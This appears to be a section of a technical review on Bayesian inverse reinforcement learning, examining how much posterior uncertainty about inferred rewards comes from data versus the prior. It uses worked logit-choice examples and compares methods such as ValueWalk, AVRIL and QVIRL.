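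For example, suppose a person has a torch and some candles for power cuts, nothing they do affects whether a power cut happens, and none happened while the observer was watching. Let the rewards for using a torch and using a candle have independent N(0, 1) priors, and suppose the choice has no later consequences. The difference between the two rewards has a variance of 2 both before and after the observation, so all of the variance comes from the prior. But the split puts all of it in the second term, because enough observation would include power cuts.

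If the building has a backup generator and never loses power, unlimited observation would include no power cuts, and the same variance of 2 belongs in the first term. An analyst must therefore specify what "unlimited data" means before using the split. The split answers a more practical question if φ is defined as the person's behaviour only in states that could occur in the record, but the unidentified term may then vary with the data. This happens when observed actions can lead to unobserved states, because the values of those states depend nonlinearly on the rewards in them.

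The prior still has some influence on the second term even when every state has been visited. In the example with ten reports, the second term is 0.453. Under the covariance split, 0.163 of that comes from shrinkage towards the prior and the rest from noise. More reports would eventually remove both.

### One posterior or a range

Statisticians disagree about whether to report the unidentified part as a single posterior from one prior or as the range of answers across all priors that the data cannot rule out.

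Giacomini and Kitagawa developed the second option. They keep one prior on φ but allow every conditional prior that gives probability 1 to the identified set, which contains all the parameter values that fit a given φ. Updating each of these priors produces a class of posteriors. An analyst can report the lowest and highest posterior means in the class, or the lowest probability that any of the posteriors gives to some event. A lower probability of 60% means the event has a posterior probability of at least 60% under every allowed conditional prior.

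The range of posterior means can be simple to calculate. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) approximates it by the posterior means of the identified set's two end points. In Gustafson's HIV survey, prevalence is lowest if all the missing results were negative and highest if they were all positive. The posterior means of these end points are 6.7% and 11.5%, compared with the single estimate of 9.1%.

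The main argument for the range is that the influence of an arbitrary conditional prior never fades. Giacomini and Kitagawa point to work by Moon and Schorfheide, who showed that with enough data a standard Bayesian interval lies inside the identified set. If 99% of the missing HIV results were positive, a central 95% interval based on the uniform prior would exclude the true prevalence in any sufficiently large survey. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) notes that decisions are affected too, because the policy chosen under a single prior continues to depend on the part of that prior that data cannot revise.

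The prior's influence can be large. Giacomini and Kitagawa re-examined a standard model of how the economy responds to monetary policy and found that, with only the signs of the responses restricted, the usual Bayesian conclusions came largely from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. But the two kinds of report don't always differ much. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), the identified sets for the effects of an oil supply shock are narrow, and the ranges are close to the standard intervals.

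Supporters of a single posterior argue that a range discards useful knowledge. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, note that researchers often have relevant information from earlier surveys or experience. The prior can show which parts of the identified set are more plausible, though it does not move the set's boundary. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) also argues for using the data to locate the region and the prior to distribute probability within it. Liao and Simoni also let researchers who have no such information report a posterior for the identified set alone.

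A single prior can also be defended as neutral when the unidentified part is bounded. *Large SVARs* (2025) uses a uniform prior that gives equal weight to parameter values that fit the data equally well. This works in its economic models because the unidentified part is a rotation, and the set of rotations is bounded. It does not work for potential shaping, because v is unbounded.

If every conditional prior is allowed, the range for any single reward runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, even when the observer knows the policy exactly. The range for the difference in Q-values between two actions in the same state is then a single number, because that difference is identified. Without further restrictions, the range therefore shows only whether a quantity is identified.

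Limits on the rewards make the range finite, but it may still be wide. In the two-place example, suppose that the observer knows the policy and also knows that every reward is between −2 and 2. Finding the smallest and largest value of each reward that fits both facts is a linear program, with these results:

| Reward | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in Y | −1 | 2 |
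| Move from X to Y | −2 | 2 |
| Move from Y to X | −2 | 2 |

Knowing the policy perfectly does not narrow the range of possible rewards for either move. But with independent N(0, 1) priors, the reward for moving from X to Y has a standard deviation of only 0.87, and that precision comes entirely from the prior.

Tamer and Walker (2026) come closest to applying the range to inferred rewards. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, they put a prior only on the probability of each choice and derive a posterior for the set of payoffs that fit those probabilities. The data can fully revise this prior. The posterior probability that no payoffs fit also serves as a test of the model. An IRL analyst could use such a test to check the assumption that rewards depend only on the state, since some policies are inconsistent with every reward of that kind.

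An analyst can also compromise between using one prior and considering all of them. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue that both extremes often represent a researcher's knowledge poorly, and they allow only priors within a chosen distance of a benchmark. Gustafson instead gives some prior weight to an assumption that would identify the answer, for example that the HIV results were missing at random. In calculations for very large samples, this reduced the typical error by 16% when the assumption held in half of the cases and increased it by 12% when it never held. An IRL analyst could similarly give some weight to the assumption that a person ignores the future, which would make v constant.

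Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, recommend reporting results from multiple priors alongside the standard posterior. For Gaussian priors over rewards, this requires no new inference from the data, because an analyst can keep the posterior over policies and change only the covariance used in the conditional prior. In the two-place example with a known policy, raising the prior variance of the moves from 1 to 100 shifts the estimated reward for moving from X to Y and increases its standard deviation from 0.87 to 6.3.

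## Why the data's share varies under nonlinear choice models

When reports depend linearly on the rewards and all errors are Gaussian, an analyst can split the posterior covariance before collecting any reports. Carere and Lie (2024) point out in *Optimal low-rank posterior covariance approximation in linear Gaussian inverse problems* that the covariance doesn't depend on the observed data, so the analyst can work out in advance which directions the data will inform.

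In a nonlinear choice model, how much a choice reveals depends on the rewards the analyst is trying to infer. The identification split still holds, but the covariance split becomes an approximation. That approximation is sometimes good, but it can also assign the data a share of zero even when the choice was informative.

### How much one choice reveals

Let d be the difference in reward between A and B. Under the logit model, a person picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). The log-likelihood of d is log p if the person picks A and log(1 − p) if they pick B. The first derivatives are β(1 − p) and −βp, and differentiating either one again gives −β²p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the expected size of this curvature, and since the curvature is the same for both choices, it is simply

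β²p(1 − p).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information about one feature's weight is β²p(1 − p)x², where x is the difference between the two options in that feature. With several features, x² becomes the matrix xxᵀ. With more than two options, p(1 − p)x² becomes the variance of the feature across the options, weighted by their choice probabilities.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the two-option formula to reward models that score language models' answers. A comparison is most informative when the options differ a lot in their features but the person could easily choose either. The paper compares a lopsided choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

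Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between A and B 20 times, and the rewards have independent N(0, 1) priors, so d has prior variance 2. The information ratio λ is then 2 × 20 × p(1 − p).

| True difference d | Probability of choosing A | Information in 20 choices | λ | Data weight, λ/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.9 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
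| 3 | 95% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

A numerical report with error variance 1 carries 1 unit of information whatever the rewards are. Twenty choices carry as much information as five such reports if the person is indifferent (d = 0), but less than one report if A is better by 3 (d = 3). It would take about 111 choices at d = 3 to match the data weight of 20 choices at d = 0.

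Statisticians who design comparison experiments have long faced this problem. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls the best design only "locally" optimal because it depends on the unknown parameters. One workaround is to assume that the person is indifferent between all the options. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that the logit information matrix is then the same as that of a linear model. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that designs based on such a linear approximation are not guaranteed to be optimal. Shen and colleagues instead calculate p from the current best estimate of the reward, so the calculated information is only as good as that estimate.

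### When every choice is the same

The Laplace approximation is the usual way to extend the covariance split to choice models. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The Gaussian's precision is the prior precision plus the information at the MAP estimate, so the linear formulas apply again.

Suppose the person picks A all 20 times. The probability of this record is p²⁰, which is about one in a million if d = 0, 38% if d = 3 and 87% if d = 5. This probability keeps rising with d, so the posterior has a peak only because of the prior. The table shows the results under two priors. The exact values come from numerical integration.

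| | Prior variance of d is 2 | Prior variance of d is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 2.65 | 4.48 |
| Exact posterior mean | 2.82 | 5.78 |
| Middle 90% of the exact posterior | 1.6 to 4.2 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Posterior variance, Laplace | 0.58 | 3.68 |
| Posterior variance, exact | 0.62 | 5.48 |
| Data weight at the MAP estimate | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Prior variance that the data removed | 69% | 73% |

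The choices rule out only low values of d, and the prior has to rule out high ones, even though the last two rows suggest that the data largely determined the posterior under both priors. When the prior variance rises from 2 to 20, the lower end of the 90% range moves by about 1 and the upper end by about 6.

How much the prior matters therefore depends on the question, so no single percentage for the data's share could describe every answer. The probability that A is better by more than 1 is over 99% under both priors, but the probability that A is better by more than 5 is 0.8% under the narrow prior and 57% under the wide one.

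The record also affects the total variance, which it cannot do in the linear case. If the person had picked each option ten times, the posterior variance under the narrow prior would be 0.19, less than a third of its value after 20 choices of A.

The Laplace approximation is too narrow here because the posterior is skewed, with a long tail towards high values of d. Under the wide prior, it underestimates the mean by 1.3 and the variance by a third. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, studied the same problem with the probit model, which replaces the logit curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution. They proved that with a Gaussian prior and pairwise choices, the posterior is then a skewed version of the normal distribution, which they could sample from exactly. In an example with seven comparisons, the Laplace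 approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the spread at some points. On six standard test problems, searches for the best option consistently did better when they used the exact posterior.

More comparisons don't necessarily remove the skew. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports strong skewness after 45 random comparisons among 25 points. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian differently, was also inaccurate there, so the problem isn't specific to matching the curvature at the peak.

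Researchers still use the Laplace approximation for learning from preferences because it is convenient. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to get Gaussian estimates of a preference function's slope and curvature, and *DT-PBO* (2025) uses it while noting that the exact posterior is skewed. The approximation also has theoretical support from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Shen and colleagues cite. Under mild conditions on the prior, the posterior covariance approaches the inverse of the Fisher information as data accumulate. For an identified difference in reward, the approximation therefore becomes accurate once the person has picked both options many times, which may take a very long record if A is much better than B.

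Astronomers have the same problem with one-sided evidence. Batalha and Wogan warn that their linearised method cannot represent a posterior that gives only an upper or lower limit or has two peaks. They recommend repeating the calculation at several reference states and then running a full Bayesian analysis on selected cases.

### A person who never makes mistakes

More reliable choices (higher β) don't always carry more Fisher information. If A is better by 1, the information from a single choice is 0.20 at β = 1, peaks at 0.44 at β ≈ 2.4, and falls to 0.005 at β = 10. A person with β = 10 would almost always pick A whether the difference were 1 or 2, so their choice does little to distinguish the two.

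In the extreme case, the person always picks the better option. The likelihood of d after one choice of A is 1 if d is positive and 0 if it is negative. With the N(0, 2) prior, the posterior is the positive half of the prior, doubled in height. Its mean is 1.13 and its variance is 2(1 − 2/π), or 0.73. The choice removes 64% of the prior variance and exactly one bit of entropy.

But the log-likelihood is flat for every positive d, so its curvature there is zero. A split based on curvature therefore gives λ = 0 and a data weight of 0. It would give a posterior variance of 2, as if the person had not chosen. All the information is in the drop at d = 0, where the curvature does not exist.

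A tiny amount of noise completely changes the approximation but hardly changes the posterior. The table compares a single choice of A by a perfectly rational person with the same choice by a person with β = 100.

| | β = 100 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior mean | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Exact posterior variance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Peak of the posterior | 0.08 | 0 |
| Variance from the curvature at the peak | 0.23 | 2 |
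| Data weight from the curvature at the peak | 0.89 | 0 |

With β = 100, the posterior peaks just above zero, where the likelihood is still levelling off and its curvature is high. The Laplace approximation therefore puts a narrow Gaussian at the edge of a wide distribution, and its variance is about three times too small. With perfect choice, the approximation uses only the curvature of the prior, which makes the variance nearly three times too large.

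This matters for IRL because some methods, including Qiao and Beling's first algorithm, assume perfect choice. An analyst who looked only at curvature would conclude that the demonstrations gave the algorithm no information about the reward.

### When the posterior cannot be wider than the prior

Even if choices are skewed and hard to summarise, they need not make the observer more uncertain. A theorem guarantees that they won't, for any Gaussian prior, if the rewards are linear in their features, the analyst knows β, and each choice has no later consequences.

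The log-likelihood of each choice is then concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Write ψ for minus the logarithm of the posterior density. Its matrix of second derivatives is

Σ₀⁻¹ + the sum over choices of β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ,

which is at least Σ₀⁻¹ in every direction. Brascamp and Lieb proved in 1976 an inequality that bounds the variance of any smooth function under such a distribution. *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) applies it to weighted sums of the unknowns and obtains

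posterior covariance ≤ the posterior average of (second derivatives of ψ)⁻¹,

where ≤ means that the inequality holds for the variance along every direction. *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (2015) gives a simpler form. If the second derivatives are at least some fixed matrix everywhere, the covariance is at most the inverse of that matrix. Here the fixed matrix is the prior precision, so the posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance along any direction, whatever the person chooses.

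For the 20 choices of A and a prior variance of 2, the first bound gives 0.68. The exact variance is 0.62, so the bound is conservative here, while the Laplace approximation is too low at 0.58. *Optimal Covariance Inflation under Gaussian Tilts* (2026) uses a version of the inequality that doesn't require a smooth density, so it covers perfectly rational choice, which cuts the prior off along a flat boundary.

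Planning can remove the guarantee. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) defines Q* as the highest value that any policy achieves. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so Q* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The log probability of a choice is β times the Q* of the chosen action minus a convex term that depends on the Q* of every action. This is a difference of two convex functions, so it need not be concave.

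For example, suppose a person can take a sure reward of 2 or go on to a later choice between A and B. Let r(A) and r(B) have independent N(0, 1) priors, and ignore discounting. A perfectly rational person goes on only if the better of A and B is worth more than 2. An observer who sees the person go on learns that at least one of them is worth more than 2, but not which one. There is a 51% chance that r(A) is above 2, and otherwise r(A) is about as uncertain as before, so its variance rises from 1 to 1.97.

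The same thing can happen when the person makes mistakes. If β = 1 and the rewards of A and B are 3 and 0, or 0 and 3, the person goes on 73% of the time. If both rewards are 1.5, the midpoint of those cases, the person goes on 38% of the time. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave, because a concave function cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

Seeing the next choice would resolve the ambiguity. If the perfectly rational person goes on and then picks A, r(A) must be above both 2 and r(B), and its variance falls to little more than a tenth. For an entropy-regularised agent, this holds more generally. In an environment without chance, the log probability of each step is β[r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)]. Summed over a record that runs until the process ends, with V = 0 at the end, this is β times

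the total reward − V(starting state) − (1 − γ) × (the sum of V over the later states).

The total reward is linear and V is convex, so the whole expression is concave and the posterior variance is again guaranteed not to exceed the prior variance. In a random environment, V(s′) becomes an average that includes states the agent did not reach. The values of those states do not cancel, so the posterior variance can again exceed the prior variance.

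### Averaging the curvature

The curvature differs from one reward function to another, so a natural fix is to average it over many of them. In *Likelihood-informed dimension reduction for nonlinear inverse problems*, Cui, Martin and colleagues (2014) average it over the posterior. They start at the posterior's peak and find the directions where the data's curvature is large compared with the prior precision. They then repeatedly draw a sample from the posterior, add the curvature there to the average and find the directions again, stopping when new samples no longer change the result much.

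In a simulated groundwater problem, the method inferred how easily water flows through each part of an area from 50 pressure measurements. The tests had up to 10,800 unknowns, but the data informed only about 20 directions. The number of directions doubled as the method added samples, so an analyst who used only the peak would have missed half of them. Cui and colleagues also mapped the variance along the informed directions and along the remaining ones. In the middle of the area, where there were no sensors, most of the variance was along the remaining directions.

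The other example concerned a satellite that measures starlight passing through the atmosphere. The 200 unknowns were the densities of four gases at 50 heights, and the method found 22 directions that the data informed. The simulated data determined the first gas's densities well, while the posterior for the fourth gas came entirely from the prior. Averaging clearly works better than using a single point for finding which parts of a complicated model the data inform at all.

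The curvature is less reliable as a measure of the data's share outside the linear-Gaussian case. *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (2018) calls methods based on it "essentially heuristics" there and develops an alternative with guaranteed error bounds. The table applies three versions of the curvature to the 20 choices of A.

| Where the curvature comes from | Data weight, prior variance 2 | Data weight, prior variance 20 |
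|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Average over the prior | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Fraction of the prior variance removed, for comparison | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Averaging over the posterior barely changes the result here, and moves it slightly further from the fraction of variance that the data removed. Averaging over the prior greatly overstates the data's share. The prior allows many rewards that would make the person nearly indifferent, which is when choices are most informative, but the 20 identical choices have already ruled those rewards out.

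The average over the prior is still useful before the data arrive. *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures* (2024) studies a "data-free" method that averages over both the unknowns and the data they might generate. For logit choices, the curvature doesn't depend on which option the person picks, so this double average reduces to an average over the prior.

Averaging the curvature does not make the data weight accurate when choice is nearly perfect. With β = 100, the average information in one choice is about 28 under either the prior or the posterior, which gives a data weight of 0.98. Almost all of this information comes from a narrow region around d = 0, where the curvature is in the thousands. With perfect choice, the curvature is zero wherever it is defined, so the average and the data weight are both 0. The true reduction in variance is 64% in both cases.

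### Strengthening the prior or the data

An analyst can also make the prior or the likelihood slightly stronger and see how much the posterior changes, instead of measuring curvature. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) does this by raising one of them to a power α close to 1. Scaling a normal prior this way divides its variance by α, while scaling the likelihood approximates having α times as many independent observations.

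In the linear-Gaussian case, this recovers the covariance split exactly. Kallioinen and colleagues don't derive this result, but it takes only two lines. If α is the power of the prior and δ is the power of the likelihood, the posterior covariance is

Σ(α, δ) = (αΣ₀⁻¹ + δGᵀN⁻¹G)⁻¹.

The derivative of an inverse matrix M⁻¹ is −M⁻¹(dM)M⁻¹, so at α = δ = 1

∂Σ/∂α = −ΣΣ₀⁻¹Σ and ∂Σ/∂δ = −ΣGᵀN⁻¹GΣ.

These are the negatives of the prior-driven and data-driven parts in Rodgers's identity. So if 80% of a reward's variance is prior-driven, making the prior 1% more precise would reduce that variance by about 0.8%, and adding 1% more data of the same kind would reduce it by about 0.2%.

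The same derivatives exist for nonlinear models. The derivative of the variance of d with respect to α is the posterior covariance between (d − mean)² and the log prior density, and the derivative with respect to δ is the posterior covariance between (d − mean)² and the log-likelihood. An analyst can estimate both from posterior samples without rerunning the inference. The table lists the negatives of these derivatives for several records, labeled as the prior part and the data part respectively.

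| Record | Posterior variance | Prior part | Data part | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10 times and B 10 times, prior variance 2 | 0.189 | 0.0187 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| A 20 times, prior variance 2 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.144 | 0.657 |
| A 20 times, prior variance 20 | 5.48 | 5.73 | 0.65 | 6.38 |
| One perfectly rational choice of A, prior variance 2 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.727 |

The parts no longer have to add up to the variance. Strengthening the prior and the likelihood together raises the whole posterior density to a power. Squaring a Gaussian density halves its variance, but squaring a skewed one can reduce the variance by more or less than half. In the third row, the prior part alone is larger than the total variance, so these numbers can't be read as percentages of a whole.

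For 20 choices of A and a prior variance of 2, the Laplace approximation attributes 29% of the remaining variance to the prior and 71% to noise in the data. Power-scaling gives a prior part of 83% and a data part of 23%. The methods differ because a stronger prior narrows the posterior in two ways. It adds precision directly, and it pulls the estimate of d down to values where the 20 choices are more informative. More choices of A push the estimate up to values where each choice is less informative, which cancels much of their benefit. The Laplace split holds the curvature at the peak fixed, so it leaves out both shifts. When the person picks each option ten times, the estimate stays at zero and the two methods nearly agree.

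Kallioinen and colleagues mainly use power-scaling to detect problems. They measure how far the whole posterior distribution moves, not just its variance, and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as a warning. If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the two may conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak.

One of their examples closely resembles the unanimous choices. They used a logistic regression, which has the same form as the logit choice model, to predict which of 200 Swiss banknotes were counterfeit from six measurements of each note. The measurements separated the genuine notes from the counterfeits perfectly, so the likelihood had no peak. Even with 200 observations, all six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and four had a likelihood sensitivity below 0.05. In simulations with 25 observations each, sensitivity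 to the prior was also high whenever the data were completely or almost separable, even though the model was correct.

For rewards, an analyst should apply the method to combinations that matter, such as the difference between two options. Kallioinen and colleagues note that individual parameters can look uninformed by the data even when the data determine a combination of them, and suggest checking the posterior's principal components or the model's predictions. They also warn against adjusting the prior until the warnings disappear. Slightly changing the prior's strength cannot reveal every kind of dependence on the prior, because it doesn't test a different mean or shape.

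If the person chooses perfectly rationally, the likelihood is always 0 or 1. Raising it to a power doesn't change it, so the data part is zero. This is correct as a prediction about more data, because a person who never makes mistakes would pick A again and the observer would learn nothing. At β = 100 the data part is about 0.005, so power-scaling, unlike the curvature, gives almost the same answer for the two nearly identical posteriors. But power-scaling doesn't measure the 64% of the prior variance that the first choice removed. Measuring that requires comparing the posterior with the original prior.

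## What Bayesian methods report about their own uncertainty

Most algorithms for computing the posterior only approximate it, and none of the main ones reports how much of the posterior's uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the prior. Some return enough information for the analyst to work this out afterwards. With others, the analyst cannot recover the split because they discard the correlations between rewards or use a tuning constant to set the width of the posterior.

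### Sampling the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function, computes the optimal Q-values, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to the prior and the fit to the demonstrations. In the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step requires solving a planning problem, which limits PolicyWalk to small environments. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when planning needs a deep neural network, one solution can take hours, and the algorithm would need thousands of them.

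*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) avoids the planning problem with an algorithm called ValueWalk. ValueWalk proposes Q-values and uses the Bellman equation to compute, in one step, the reward that would produce them. It then evaluates the prior at that reward and the likelihood at those Q-values. On a grid with 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. On a 3 × 3 grid, where both were practical, their posteriors matched.

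In the small grid, the agent starts in the top left corner. It gets a reward of 10 in the top right corner, where the process ends, and −30 in the square between them. The rewards depend only on the state, and each has an independent prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After 50 steps of behaviour with β = 3, the posterior still allowed the final reward to be positive or mildly negative. The agent might be heading for the top right corner because the reward there is positive, or because ending the process avoids worse rewards elsewhere. In the samples, the final reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too.

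More demonstrations would not settle this. The argument isn't in the paper, but it follows from the identification split. If γ = 0.9 and the agent receives the final reward once, lowering that reward by 10 and each of the other eight by 1 lowers the value of every state by 10, so the agent's choices stay the same. Under the independent priors, this unidentified direction alone preserves at least 100/108, or 93%, of the final reward's prior variance, no matter how many demonstrations are observed. It preserves less than 1% of the prior variance of each other reward.

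This is visible in the joint samples but not in a histogram of one reward at a time. The unidentified component of each sample is proportional to 10 × (final reward) + (sum of the other eight), so an analyst can separate it from the rest with the method described earlier for posterior samples, although ValueWalk does not do so itself.

### AVRIL: one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards

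Sampling is slow. On standard control problems, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution q to be as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

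AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which define q. The other gives a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step, AVRIL maximises

log-probability of the action − KL(q, prior) + κ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) ).

The last term links the networks, because Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply. The constant κ (λ in the paper) sets the strength of this link.

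A single set of Q-values implies a single reward function, so it is odd to pair it with a distribution over rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the idea "theoretically suspect". In the identification split, choosing one set of Q-values also chooses one v, although the true posterior must keep all its uncertainty about v given the policy. Any width that remains in q comes from slack in the tie between q and the Q-values.

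A short calculation from the objective, which the paper doesn't give, shows how much slack that is. Let the prior variance of a reward be τ² and let q have variance u. When the mean of q agrees with the reward that the Q-values imply, the terms that contain u are

½(1 − κ) log u − u/(2τ²).

They are greatest at u = (1 − κ)τ². With κ = 0.5, the reported variance is half the prior variance, whether there are ten demonstrations or ten thousand. At κ = 1 or above, the expression keeps rising as u falls to zero, so the posterior collapses to a point. The data affect the width of q only through disagreement between the mean and the implied reward, which can widen q.

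Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity when they tested a version of AVRIL that knows how the environment works. On a 3 × 3 grid with κ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. Raising κ to 0.5 pushed it below 0.001 in eight states, and lowering κ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. The formula may explain why the standard deviation collapsed at such a low κ. If this version applies the tie once for each of a state's five actions but the prior penalty only once, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2.

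Chan and van der Schaar's uncertainty estimates look sensible in their own gridworld, where the standard deviation of the reward was high in states the expert rarely visited and low in states it visited often. This is useful for seeing where the demonstrations went, but it doesn't show whether they determined the reward there. In the 3 × 3 grid, for example, the agent always reaches one state whose reward stays almost as uncertain as it was before the demonstrations.

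In the paper's test on intensive-care records, AVRIL also predicted decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods. Accurate predictions require good Q-values but not a good posterior, so this result doesn't show whether q has the right width.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same objective, including κ, to language models, treating each token as an action. It reports better reward models than the Bradley-Terry method. It also aims to infer a reward for every intermediate token, instead of only the difference in reward between two whole answers. But the choice of tokens identifies those intermediate rewards only up to potential shaping, so the prior penalty determines which of the possible rewards the method infers.

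### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues designed QVIRL (published August 2026) to keep the speed of variational inference without holding the Q-values fixed. It puts a joint Gaussian distribution on the optimal Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of coordinates, and Q-values with nearby coordinates are highly correlated.

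The Bellman equation relates each reward to the value of the next state, which is the highest of several uncertain Q-values. The maximum of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which takes the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The rewards then have a joint Gaussian distribution too. Training balances the probability of the recorded actions against the KL divergence between this distribution and the prior.

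Because QVIRL keeps covariances, an analyst can calculate the variance of any combination of rewards, including the unidentified ones, which is an advantage over AVRIL. However, QVIRL's training loss differs from the standard variational loss, and the difference affects the width of the posterior. The standard loss averages the log-probability of each action over q, whereas QVIRL averages the probability first and then takes the logarithm.

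The difference shows up in the earlier example of 20 choices between A and B, with β = 1 and a prior variance of 2 for the reward difference. The paper does not include this calculation. If the person picks each option ten times, the best mean for the reward difference is zero, and the average probability of picking A is ½ however wide the distribution is. Only the prior penalty then affects the width, so minimizing QVIRL's loss gives the prior variance of 2, while the exact posterior variance is 0.19. If the person picks A all 20 times, minimizing the loss gives about 0.69, close to the exact 0.62.

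The loss works well for one-sided records, but it can treat a person who is clearly indifferent like someone nobody has observed. An analyst would then attribute uncertainty to the prior when the data had removed it.

### The test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. In each grid, an expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. They chose the κ that made AVRIL best match ValueWalk's samples on ten other grids, which gave AVRIL an extra advantage.

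| | QVIRL | ValueWalk | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 90% | 89% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.44 | −2.43 | −7.57 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow, and QVIRL's are about as good as those from sampling. But good coverage doesn't mean that the data determined the intervals, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same distribution they gave the methods as a prior, with mean −1 and a spread of 3. An analyst who ignored every demonstration and reported the prior's 90% interval would also have been right 90% of the time.

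The log density is more informative. If the spread of 3 is a standard deviation, the prior alone would average −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL and ValueWalk. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so the posterior for a typical state was still determined mostly by the prior.

Little of that remaining width is uncertainty that no demonstrations could remove. As in the 3 × 3 grid, one shift of all the rewards changes no choice, but here the resulting uncertainty is spread over about a dozen terminal states. With γ = 0.9, the shift preserves roughly 8% of the prior variance of each terminal reward and less than 0.1% for every other state. Demonstrations from the unvisited states would remove most of the rest. A coverage score cannot distinguish this case from one where further demonstrations would be useless.

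The design also made QVIRL's loss unlikely to go wrong, because with 25 steps spread over 64 states, the expert would seldom have made opposite choices in the same state.

### Sharp edges and near-Gaussian posteriors

An example in QVIRL's appendix has a nearly Gaussian posterior under a Gaussian prior, which supports the method's Gaussian form. In the ValueWalk paper, by contrast, the joint posterior for some pairs of rewards has a sharp edge where the probability drops to almost nothing, and Bajgar and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian could not capture it. The papers share several authors, and both use a Gaussian prior and a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle.

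Most of the disagreement arises because the edges appear in plots of two rewards together, while QVIRL's appendix plots one quantity at a time. Suppose that the rewards of A and B have independent N(0, 1) priors and that a perfectly rational person picks A. The joint posterior drops straight to zero at the line r(A) = r(B), but the distribution of r(A) alone is a smooth, almost symmetrical hump with a skewness of only 0.14. A joint Gaussian with the same means and covariances would fit each reward's own distribution well but give a 9% probability to B being better, which the choice has ruled out.

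The assessment in the appendix is also more favourable for state values than for rewards. According to the appendix, some of the reward posteriors in the same experiment are visibly non-Gaussian, and many of these have a long tail towards low rewards. This agrees with ValueWalk's strongly skewed posterior for the obstacle.

Under the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities switch from low to high over a range of values about 1/β wide. How abrupt this switch looks also depends on the scale of the prior. In ValueWalk's small grid, the range is a thirtieth of the prior standard deviation, so the switch is abrupt. In the 8 × 8 grids it is about a sixth, so the switch is more gradual, and the posteriors for most rewards there barely differ from their Gaussian prior anyway. QVIRL's 3 × 3 grid has a much wider prior, with a standard deviation of 66, so its joint posterior probably has abrupt drops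 too.

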